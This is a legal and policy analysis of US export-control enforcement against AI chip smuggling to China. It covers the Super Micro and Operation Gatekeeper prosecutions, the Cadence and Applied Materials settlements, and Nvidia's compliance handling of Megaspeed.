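Prosecutors usually call a BIS engineer or licensing officer to explain how the rules classify the goods. In Yuan's case, Fox placed the H200 boards under 4A090.a and some Super Micro servers under 5A002.z, the number for encryption products that also meet the AI chip thresholds. He could not classify 14 boxes of H200s without more information about their specifications. He also could not identify the model of 23 boards because someone had altered the labels. Fake labels can therefore make the crime harder to prove as well as to detect.

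In the Super Micro case, most evidence about the hardware will probably have to come from sales and production records, because the servers are in China.

#### No license

BIS can search its own records to see whether an export was licensed. According to the Justice Department, neither the defendants in the Super Micro case nor the manufacturer had a license for the exports in that case. Fox found no license or application for the goods in New Jersey.

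Proving that the export needed a license can be harder. Before November 2026, a seller could generally ship H100s to an ordinary Malaysian customer without one, so prosecutors had to show that the seller knew the chips were going on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) gives an example from the case of Greg Lui, whom prosecutors charged that fall. A packing list showed 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China.

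Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore now need a license too, so prosecutors can often build a case on the first leg of the journey alone.

On the day prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. Defense lawyers can use this effectively before a jury, but it is a weak legal argument because the new policy still required a license. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the Supreme Court let the government prosecute an arms exporter even though the president had since lifted the embargo. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer, said in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* that the Justice Department still has to enforce the law as it stood at the time.

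#### Willfulness

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales, the Supreme Court held that a person acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which law it breaks. Courts have generally applied the same test to export crimes. A salesperson who ships an H100 to Shenzhen without realizing it needs a license has not committed a crime under ECRA, though the company may face a civil penalty.

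Defendants rarely admit what they knew, so prosecutors rely on concealment as evidence of knowledge. Building thousands of fake servers, for example, suggests that the people involved knew the sale was illegal. But prosecutors also have to connect the concealment to each defendant. Sun's work with the hair dryer does not show what Liaw knew, so they will need other evidence against Liaw, such as the encrypted messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed Chinese delivery addresses and how to deceive the compliance team. Sun could testify if he cooperates, but jurors are not allowed to treat his guilty plea as proof of Liaw's guilt.

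The evidence about Yuan's state of mind is more mixed. Someone asked him in a group chat to make sure the inspectors did not mention China, and he replied "Alright." When another person wanted fake labels on a separate batch of chips, Yuan told an employee not to attach them. Fox's witness says Yuan worried that the labels would look suspicious, which suggests he knew what they were for. His lawyer can argue that he was refusing to take part in a deception. After BIS detained the goods, Yuan wrote that the company should decide its response "based on the facts". Prosecutors allege that he then helped prepare a false story.

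### Related charges and penalties

Prosecutors usually add charges that do not depend entirely on the export rules:

| Charge | What prosecutors must show | Maximum prison term | Defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating ECRA, or conspiring to | A willful breach of the export rules, or an agreement to commit one | 20 years | Liaw, Chang, Sun, Yuan, Lui |
| Smuggling from the United States | An illegal export, made knowingly or fraudulently | 10 years | Hsu, Lui |
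| False export information | Knowingly filing false or misleading shipping data | 5 years | Hsu |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | An agreement to obstruct the government's work by deceit | 5 years | Liaw, Chang, Sun |
| Conspiracy to launder money | An agreement to move money to promote a crime or hide its proceeds | 20 years | Lui |

The conspiracy charge against Yuan is especially important because he allegedly joined the scheme on May 21, 2025, after BIS had found the chips. The goods he tried to recover were never going to reach China, but this is a weak defense because conspiracy law punishes the agreement even if the plan could not have succeeded.

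False paperwork gives prosecutors a simpler case. To convict someone of filing false export information, they need to show that the person knew, for example, that a box marked "adapters" held something else, but not that the person knew about licenses. Lying to a private company such as Lenovo isn't part of that offense, but it can help prove willfulness, and it may lead the company to unknowingly file false information with the government.

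Gong is charged with conspiring to smuggle. The Justice Department lists the maximum sentence as 10 years, but lists 5 years for the same kind of charge in the Super Micro case. The general federal conspiracy law allows only 5 years, so the 10-year figure may be the maximum for smuggling itself.

ECRA also allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A separate federal law permits a fine of twice the gain or loss from a crime, so Hao Global could owe far more. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction. For $510 million worth of servers, that would be just over $1 billion. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

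Prison terms may be much shorter than the maximum. In June 2026, a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The extra day makes a prisoner eligible for time off for good behavior.

Defense lawyers can also seek shorter sentences by arguing that the AI chip controls are not "national security controls". Federal sentencing guidelines recommend 63 to 78 months for a first offender who evades such controls, before any adjustments, but only 15 to 21 months for most other export violations. Fox notes that the regulations' formal reasons for controlling AI chips are "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism". Prosecutors can answer that BIS adopted the chip controls to protect national security, whatever formal reasons it listed.

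### Who builds a case

BIS special agents often begin the investigation. They can detain goods, make arrests and work undercover. Fox had investigated drug trafficking before he joined BIS in 2024, and much of his chip case resembled a narcotics investigation. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations also worked on Gatekeeper.

A US Attorney's office works with Justice Department headquarters to decide whether to bring charges, then takes the case to court. The headquarters lawyers work in the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section of the National Security Division. US Attorney's offices generally need the division's approval to charge export crimes. The department's announcements of the Super Micro and Gatekeeper cases list nine prosecutors, five from US Attorney's offices and four from the section.

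In civil cases, lawyers from the BIS chief counsel's office draft the charges, negotiate settlements and, if necessary, argue before an administrative law judge. They only have to show that a violation probably occurred, and usually do not have to prove fault. A company can face civil and criminal cases over the same exports.

These lawyers also help BIS obtain temporary denial orders, which can stop a company from trading in American items for up to 180 days if a violation seems imminent. BIS can issue one without hearing from the company first, so an order can protect chips still in a warehouse much sooner than an indictment could.

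#### Secret evidence

The public accounts of both cases draw on chat messages, shipping records and camera footage rather than intelligence reports. If an intelligence agency had helped the investigators, prosecutors might have to search its files for material that could help the defense. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can let prosecutors give the defense a summary in place of a classified document. If the judge finds the summary unfair and the government still refuses to release the original, the government may have to drop the charge.

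#### Witnesses and defendants abroad

An American court cannot force a Chinese citizen in Shenzhen to testify. Prosecutors can ask the Chinese government for help, but Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Agents can get around these limits by using other evidence. In his complaint, Fox relied on an employee in Virginia, an undercover agent and messages in a group chat.

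Bringing suspects to the United States is also difficult. The country has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan, and Chang is a Taiwanese citizen. Taiwan can prosecute smugglers itself. In September 2026, it charged nine people over exports of Nvidia B300s to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. In 2020, a Canadian judge allowed the US extradition case against Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, to continue because lying to a bank was also fraud in Canada. A prosecutor who expects to need extradition therefore has good reason to look for fraud.

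Meng returned to China in 2021 under a deal with prosecutors. A Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei in November 2026, nearly eight years after the first charges, and no individuals were on trial (The Korea Times, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*, 2026). Huawei plans to appeal.

### Do the cases deter smuggling?

The Justice Department announces chip cases one at a time, and its announcements give no running total. These are some of the largest:

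| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | At least $510 million allegedly diverted | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one defendant last reported at large |
| Lui, California | More than $300 million allegedly smuggled | Charged in fall 2026 |
| Gatekeeper, Texas | At least $160 million in exports and attempts | Hsu and his company guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
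| Florida | 400 A100s allegedly exported | Four people charged in November 2025 |

Nicholas Ganjei, the US Attorney in Houston, called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. He said agents had kept about $100 million worth of chips from leaving the country, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu agreed to buy about $160 million worth, and Fox puts his actual purchases at $60 million or more. The $100 million figure is therefore plausible, but much of it would be chips that Hsu ordered and never bought.

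The objection that prosecutors act after the chips have gone applies most strongly to the other large cases. Lui allegedly shipped chips in 2023 and 2024 and was charged at least two years later. By then BIS was licensing sales to China of the H200, a better chip than any he is accused of smuggling. The objection applies only partly to the Florida case, where the defendants allegedly got two shipments out before agents stopped the next two, which included 50 H200s and ten supercomputers, according to Fortune (2025).

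But even a late prosecution could discourage the next smuggler. Nvidia told Bloomberg that smuggling is "a losing proposition", according to Cybernews' *US arrests tech executive over alleged $300M GPU diversion to China*, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in that being true. Hsu's behavior suggests otherwise, since he looked for another route after losing the Atlanta shipment. Sun allegedly staged the fake servers for Commerce in December 2025, the month after the Florida charges became public. By then he was hiding exports that had already taken place, so this is weak evidence about whether the charges might have stopped him from starting.

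Research on crime generally finds that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence, so BIS's small enforcement staff is a serious weakness. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that a single shipment of advanced chips could cost more than BIS's annual enforcement budget, CyberScoop reports. The New Jersey seizure depended on a tip. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that a bill in Congress to reward whistleblowers could produce more tips.

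Prosecutions probably affect established companies more than they affect people like Hsu, who used a shell company with almost no assets. A server manufacturer has licenses, customers and a share price to lose. The Super Micro indictment gives the company's competitors reason to count servers in person and test whether they work. This could make smuggling harder even if no individual smuggler fears prison.

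The effect of prosecutions on smuggling will be difficult to measure. Smuggling of H200s could fall because of the prosecutions, or because Chinese companies can now buy some of those chips legally. Smuggling of newer chips such as the B200 is a better test, since the policy allowing H200 sales does not cover them.

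## Defending a company: the Cadence settlement

Cadence Design Systems, a California company, sells software and hardware for designing chips. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and settled a civil case with BIS. Both cases concerned sales to a Chinese military university that had been buying Cadence's products under another name. Cadence took a one-time charge of $140.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cadence Design Admits to Illegally Supplying China, Pays Fine* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump represented the company.

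The university was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to China's Central Military Commission. BIS put it on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American processors in supercomputers believed to support nuclear weapons work. After that, Cadence needed a license to send it anything subject to the EAR. Cadence's export control officer, its only one until 2019, emailed colleagues about the listing the same day.

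Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to NUDT under the alias Central South CAD Center (CSCC). According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues that May to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters. Technicians installed the equipment on NUDT's campus. By September 2020 Cadence had made 56 unlawful exports worth $45.3 million. The products had low-level classifications, and the sales were illegal because of the customer.

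### The internal alarm

In mid-2020, after BIS widened its rules on military customers, Cadence's compliance staff reviewed the company's Chinese accounts. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but found NUDT email addresses among its contacts. Cadence stopped exports to CSCC that September and dropped it as a customer.

A lawyer who discovers an unlawful export also has to work out what the client may do with the goods already delivered. Under General Prohibition Ten of the EAR, nobody may sell, transfer, finance or service an item if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it, so even a routine repair can be a second violation.

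Cadence broke this rule within weeks. It agreed to move CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer that shared staff with CSCC. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, a deputy general counsel supplied draft letters for the transfer. When a colleague raised the problem of equipment on loan to CSCC, the lawyer asked whether failing to resolve it might affect revenue from a new deal. Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium until February 2021, and stopped dealing with the company on March 31, eight days before BIS listed it.

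### Documents and interviews

BIS sent Cadence an administrative subpoena in February 2021, and a grand jury subpoena followed in November 2023. When a subpoena arrives, a defense lawyer first makes sure nobody destroys evidence. The lawyer tells employees to keep their files, has the company switch off automatic deletion, and identifies the "custodians", the people whose emails and phones are likely to matter. If messages disappear after that, the company may face an obstruction charge as well as the original case.

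Cadence's internal investigation largely overlapped with the government's. The company searched for key documents, gave prosecutors some that hurt its case, arranged interviews and presented its findings. It also signed tolling agreements, which pause the time limit for bringing a case.

The records Cadence produced came from outside China. The Department of Justice withheld full credit for cooperation because Cadence had not taken the initiative to obtain certain employee communications or arrange interviews with some staff in China. Chinese restrictions on sending data to foreign authorities may have contributed to these gaps. A firm handling such a case needs Chinese counsel early to find out which records it can lawfully send abroad and to document its attempts to get the rest.

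### Privilege

In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers in an internal investigation. The privilege protects the conversation but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors normally cannot demand a lawyer's notes of an interview with a salesperson, but they can question the salesperson about the same events.

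The privilege belongs to the company, which can later give it up and hand the interview notes to prosecutors. Lawyers therefore warn employees at the start of an interview that they represent only the company. Cadence obtained separate counsel for its employees, whose interests could differ sharply from its own. The plea agreement protects Cadence and its affiliates, but not individuals, from further charges over the same conduct.

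Cadence gave the government detailed factual presentations, a common way to share an investigation's findings without handing over the lawyers' analysis. The agreement lets the company keep withholding privileged material as long as it lists what it withholds and can justify each claim of privilege.

### Whether to self-disclose

Cadence had its best chance to make a voluntary self-disclosure in the five months between discovering the conduct in September 2020 and receiving the subpoena. BIS gives credit only if a company comes forward before, or at about the same time as, the government learns of the conduct and starts investigating. The window may have been shorter than five months, since agents often work on a case for some time before sending a subpoena.

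A disclosure can halve the starting point for a civil penalty. It also lets a company ask BIS for permission to keep dealing with goods that it exported unlawfully. Cadence could have asked for this permission before it transferred anything to Phytium. Since 2024, BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason to increase the penalty.

But a disclosure may alert the government to conduct it would never have found. The company generally has 180 days after its first notice to deliver a full account, and by then it may have uncovered far more than it expected. Employees may need their own lawyers, and shareholders may sue.

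Reporting a violation to BIS does not secure credit from prosecutors. The Justice Department's National Security Division wanted companies to report potentially criminal violations to it directly, and Cadence got no disclosure credit because it had not done so in time. Under the division's policy, a company that disclosed, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could usually expect to avoid prosecution and a fine. But the policy made exceptions for aggravating factors, such as sensitive military customers or the involvement of senior managers, so Cadence might still have had to plead guilty even if it had disclosed.

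### Negotiating with two agencies

BIS and the Justice Department applied different standards to the same sales. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who its customer was, while the plea agreement required the company to admit that it had acted willfully. Cadence's lawyers had to negotiate the wording of the settlement and the plea together, because each agency could use an admission made to the other as evidence.

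They also had to keep Cadence from paying twice. The agencies credited part of each other's penalties:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| BIS civil penalty | $95,312,000 |
| Criminal fine | $72,488,508 |
| Forfeiture | $45,305,317 |
| Total before credits | $213,105,825 |
| Credits between the agencies | −$72,488,508 |
| Amount payable | $140,617,317 |

After the credits, BIS and the Justice Department each received $47,656,000, and Justice also received the forfeiture. The negotiators almost certainly chose the amounts to produce that split.

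To set the criminal fine, the parties doubled a gain of $45.3 million to reach the legal maximum, then subtracted 20 percent for cooperation and remediation. That discount was worth $18.1 million, a quarter of what Cadence saved through the credits.

The "gain" included the full market value, about $9.9 million, of equipment that Cadence had only lent to CSCC, so it was not the same as profit. Before credits, each $1 million in the agreed gain added $1.6 million to the fine and $1 million to the forfeiture. A defense team therefore has good reason to bring in accountants before it agrees to a figure for the gain.

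### How BIS sets a civil penalty

BIS's penalty guidelines, which it revised in September 2024, begin with two questions: was the violation "egregious", and did the company disclose it? Egregious cases tend to involve willful or reckless conduct, managers who knew about it, or serious harm to national security. Applied to the $45.3 million in exports to CSCC, the guidelines give these starting points:

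| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction value: $22.7 million | Up to the transaction value: $45.3 million |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $45.3 million | Up to the legal maximum: $90.6 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure. A weak compliance program or an attempt to hide the violation can raise it, though never above the legal maximum. Exceptional cooperation, prompt repairs to the compliance program, or evidence that BIS would probably have granted a license can lower it. BIS decides the size of the adjustment in each case. For example, a 25 percent reduction would bring the penalty in an egregious case from $90.6 million to about $68 million. If the company had disclosed the same conduct in time, the penalty after the same reduction would be about $34 million.

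Cadence's actual civil penalty covered 61 violations: the 56 exports, the completed transfer to Phytium, an attempted transfer of hardware, and downloads by three other companies on the Entity List, including Huawei and SMIC. Cadence had ended its business with those three, but gaps in its systems let them download software, mostly without the keys needed to use it. BIS did not publish a breakdown of the $95.3 million penalty. Since the total is more than twice the value of the 56 exports, BIS almost certainly treated those exports as egregious.

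### Living with the settlement

Cadence is on probation for three years, which the government can extend by up to a year. It must report annually to prosecutors on its compliance program and promptly tell them about evidence of any new criminal export violation. At the end, senior officers must certify that the company met its obligations, and a false certification could be a crime. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because Cadence had already hired experienced compliance staff and improved its customer screening.

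BIS separately ordered two internal audits, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028. If Cadence breaks the terms, it could lose its export licenses. It also must not publicly contradict the facts it admitted, so its lawyers have to check press releases and court filings for years.

### Applied Materials and a mistaken test

In February 2026, the chipmaking equipment company Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS $252.5 million. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* ranks this as the second-highest penalty in the bureau's history.

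Applied Materials made ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. BIS told the company in September 2020 that it needed a license to send them to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and put SMIC on the Entity List that December. The company applied for licenses to ship from its factory in Massachusetts. While it waited, it sent partly built machines and the remaining parts to South Korea, finished them there and shipped them to SMIC without a license. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 such shipments and two attempts, worth $126.3 million in all.

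The company's trade staff believed that the work done in Korea made the machines foreign products. They used "substantial transformation", a test from customs law that does not appear in the EAR, and gave great weight to the hours of labor in Korea. They manually overrode the computer system that blocked shipments to SMIC. According to BIS, the machines remained American because production began in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there.

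| | Cadence | Applied Materials |
|---|---|---|
| What it shipped | Chip design tools to an alias of a listed university | Ion implanters to a listed chipmaker through South Korea |
| How it read the rule | Staff knew the customer needed a license and hid its identity | Trade staff thought no license was necessary |
| Disclosure | None in time for credit from Justice | Probably none that earned credit from BIS |
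| Cost as a multiple of the goods' value | About 3.1 | 2 |

The entry on Applied Materials' disclosure is an inference from the size of the penalty. BIS imposed the legal maximum, whereas a qualifying disclosure would have cut the starting point for the penalty to half the maximum or less.

The mistaken reading did not reduce the civil penalty, but it may have kept the case from becoming criminal, because prosecutors would have had to prove willfulness. *Applied Materials to pay $252 million over illegal exports to China* (Freifeld and Ward, 2026) reports that prosecutors had been investigating the company. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission later closed their inquiries without action, according to a company statement reported by TrendForce. Prosecutors may have had other reasons to drop the matter.

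BIS also announced that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer worked at Cadence.

### The everyday work of an export practice

Most clients never receive a subpoena, so their lawyers spend more time helping them classify products, apply for licenses and check customers. Applied Materials had applied for more than 1,100 licenses by the time it settled.

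A firm that is unsure how to classify a product can ask BIS for a ruling, which the bureau is supposed to give within 14 days under the regulations. But the ruling only assigns the product a classification number and does not decide whether the EAR apply to it. For that, Applied Materials would have needed an advisory opinion, which is BIS's written answer to a question about how the rules apply to a planned transaction. BIS aims to issue these within 30 days.

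Many companies prefer not to ask BIS because it may exceed its target response time while a customer looks for another supplier, and because an unfavorable answer makes it much harder to claim later that the company misunderstood the rule. They can instead rely on a law firm's written opinion, which is faster but does not bind BIS.

Checking the customer for a data center project takes both legal research and investigation. Suppose a client plans to sell servers to a new company in Thailand. The lawyer traces the buyer's owners, compares the delivery address with the lease, and asks who will pay for the servers and who will rent the computing power, since conflicting answers are a red flag.

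The Cadence case shows why these checks should include people outside the compliance department. CSCC's address in Cadence's database, 54 Beiya Road, did not exist, but 54 Deya Road was on NUDT's campus. In April 2020 a credit manager wrote that there was "literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. A finance executive suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and Cadence then exported another $15.6 million in products to it. A lawyer could ask the client's finance team to send such information to compliance instead of treating it only as a credit problem.

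Firms also draft contract terms. Cadence had obtained a letter of assurance from CSCC in 2019 and a signed certificate from Phytium in 2020, but neither protected it, because its own employees knew facts that cast doubt on them. A data center contract is more useful if it lets the seller check the buyer's promises, for example by inspecting the servers and seeing a current list of remote users. The seller may also want the right to suspend deliveries if the buyer's ownership changes.

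Firms often comment on proposed rules through trade associations, so that individual clients do not have to describe their own plans in public.

### How advice becomes the working rule

BIS cannot answer every question about its rules, and courts rarely answer them either. When Cadence settled, it gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review, as companies usually do. No court tests BIS's legal reasoning in such cases, but lawyers still study it closely because it shows what the bureau is likely to penalize next.

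Law firms quickly turn each settlement into advice. Hughes Hubbard (2025) published lessons for compliance staff the day after the Cadence announcement and linked them to its earlier guidance. In *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), Arnold & Porter told clients that the case showed BIS's continued focus on semiconductor technology and the routes it travels.

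This advice can give an unclear rule a practical meaning. For example, the remote access rule doesn't define "significant" computing power. If several large firms tell clients it means more than 12 million TPP, operators will put that number in their contracts and screening software. Banks and insurers will then ask for it, and smaller firms will recommend it as standard practice. BIS could still choose another figure, but that would disrupt an industry that had already settled on one.

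The Applied Materials order leaves a similar gap. BIS decided that assembly abroad does not make a product foreign when it adds little or nothing from other countries, but did not decide what happens when half the parts come from Korean suppliers. Until it does, most companies will rely on whatever written advice their lawyers are willing to give.

Even a widely shared reading of a rule is only a prediction about what BIS will accept. If BIS rejects that reading, every client that followed it may have violations to disclose.

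### Selling up to the limit

Critics can object that law firms help companies sell as much as possible to the customers the controls are meant to restrict. Applied Materials' own trade staff began discussing the move to South Korea in spring 2020, before BIS restricted SMIC, to prepare for possible restrictions. A client could easily hire a law firm to design a similar plan that complied with the rules.

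Defenders of the work reply that BIS sets a threshold after weighing security against the cost of lost sales, so a company just below it is doing what the government decided to allow. If BIS thinks the threshold is too generous, it can lower it. Lawyers also stop sales. Cadence's legal team ended an 18-year relationship with CSCC that a regional vice president had repeatedly defended.

I find this reply persuasive for clear rules, where the lawyer applies a limit that someone else chose.

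It is weaker where the rule is unclear, because a firm that adopts the more permissive reading helps set the limit, and its client may ship for years before BIS objects. Applied Materials paid the maximum penalty, but the 54 machines had already gone to SMIC.

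## Trade compliance inside a chipmaker: Nvidia and Megaspeed

A chipmaker's compliance staff can check every customer, while a law firm usually sees only the deals its clients bring to it. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips before Nvidia cut it off in 2025. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of the chips to China, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Megaspeed denies doing so, according to The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026).

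### The investigation

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese video game company in 2023, *The New York Times* reported in October 2025. The Commerce and Justice Departments did not describe their investigation publicly until November 17, 2026, in a joint statement summarized in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The first four entries in this table come from that statement:

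| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation into Megaspeed |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| October 29, 2026 | *The New York Times* reports that US officials believe Alice Huang passed information to Beijing |
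| November 12, 2026 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| Late November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Nvidia's board reinstates Huang the same day |
| December 1–2, 2026 | Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answer lawmakers' questions under oath in closed sessions |
| December 3, 2026 | Huang testifies publicly before the Senate Banking Committee |

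The Justice Department took over the criminal side of the investigation after the June 2025 inspection. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

Teter gave lawmakers a later date for the block, saying he directed it in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. If Nvidia was still supplying Megaspeed between June and October, it did so after Commerce had asked about the customer. Teter may have misremembered or meant a later order that widened the June block, for instance to Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix. Nvidia's shipping records should settle the question.

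Jensen Huang has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The affair matters for compliance because he ran Nvidia, the supplier, while she was an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to a CNN report cited by MeriTalk.

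The House Foreign Affairs Committee summary also describes a 2025 meeting at which Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives discussed Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang with her and a Megaspeed lawyer. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to find out what was going on. He talked to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Kessler, the head of BIS, who sent him to the enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. When lawmakers asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favor to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

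A supplier can legitimately ask BIS about a suspicious customer to help it decide whether to ship. But Teter had just spoken to the person under investigation, so his questions could look like an attempt to learn about the case for her. A more cautious general counsel would have sent an outside lawyer who had no contact with Megaspeed. Democratic lawmakers have since opened an inquiry into how much Nvidia influenced Commerce's investigation, according to SGGP's *Mỹ đưa Megaspeed vào danh sách đen*.

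### Designing a chip to fit the rules

Compliance work can start before a chip has any customers. Engineers tell the lawyers what performance they expect, and the lawyers work out which destinations will need a license. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia created the A800 and H800 for China (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Board Forms National Security, Export Control Panel*, 2026). The A800 had the same processing power as Nvidia's A100, but its connection speed was 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, which BIS restricted.

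That design worked for about a year, until BIS changed the test. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only 2,368. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license anyway, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Its lawyers could calculate the TPP correctly and still not know whether the government would allow the sale.

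Designing a weaker chip for China does nothing to catch diversion. It can even increase the incentive to divert chips, since buyers there still want the full version that Nvidia sells in Singapore.

### Finding out who the customer is

Nvidia sells many of its chips to server manufacturers and distributors, which sell the finished machines to data centers. It can screen those partners but often depends on them to name the final buyer. A compliance lawyer therefore writes contracts that require partners to report each buyer, apply Nvidia's restrictions to that buyer and stop deliveries when Nvidia tells them to.

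Commerce asked Nvidia about both direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Indirect sales remain a weak point because a server manufacturer that hasn't heard about a block can keep filling orders from its own stock. Teter testified that Nvidia had blocked other companies in Alice Huang's network since November, but indicated that it might not have told the server manufacturers that supply Southeast Asia.

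The next step is to find out who owns the buyer, because even before November 2026 a sale of AI chips to Singapore needed a license if the buyer's ultimate parent was Chinese. Megaspeed's origins gave Nvidia a reason to ask who had owned it since the split and who was paying for its purchases. Nvidia might have found both answers in corporate registers and bank references, though these would not have revealed a shareholder secretly holding a stake for someone else, or what intelligence agencies had overheard.

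A buyer's connection to China was not by itself a reason for Nvidia's staff to refuse a sale. Customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of the company's revenue in the quarter ending July 26, 2026, according to Observer.

In May 2025, BIS published a list of red flags for chip diversion. They include a buyer who received no advanced chips before October 2022 and a data center without enough power or cooling to run what it ordered. Megaspeed, founded in 2023, would have raised the first flag, but so would many honest companies, because much of the AI chip rental business is new. The guidance came out the same month that Commerce asked Nvidia for its records, too late to help with most of Megaspeed's orders.

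Little is known about how Nvidia handled these checks. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not know or could not recall what research Nvidia had done on Megaspeed or why it stopped selling to the company.

### Counting the chips

After delivery, a chipmaker can visit the data center and check that the hardware is there. According to Observer, Huang told Bloomberg on October 29, 2026, that Nvidia had counted every GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells) deployed at Megaspeed. Senator Warren rejected this at the December hearing, saying the chips were "reportedly popping up illegally" in data centers and in a project in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No court has tested either claim.

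Both could be true, because a count of deployed chips covers the ones Megaspeed installed and would miss a chip sent to Shanghai straight from a warehouse. To detect that chip, Nvidia would have to compare the count with everything it and its partners had shipped. It would also have to match serial numbers and switch the machines on, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly filled a warehouse with replicas.

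Teter told lawmakers that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six servers, and a large data center can lose track of that many through repairs and poor records. But a compliance lawyer should ask for a written explanation before the next shipment, because a smuggler who has moved 50 chips without being questioned may try to move more.

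Site visits also reveal little about who uses the chips. A Chinese company could rent every server in a building, and inspectors would find all the hardware in place.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had earlier resisted putting tracking devices in its products (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*).

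A smuggler is unlikely to send reports from Shanghai, so the warning would have to come from chips that stop reporting. Nvidia has not explained what it will do when that happens. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for customers who fail to comply. A buyer who claims to want servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did in the Super Micro case, may not count as a neocloud.

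### Who can stop a sale

When a check turns up a problem, compliance staff place a hold on the order, and nothing ships until someone releases it. The hold is only advice if a sales executive can release it. It is a veto if only the compliance team can, although the chief executive may still be able to overrule them.

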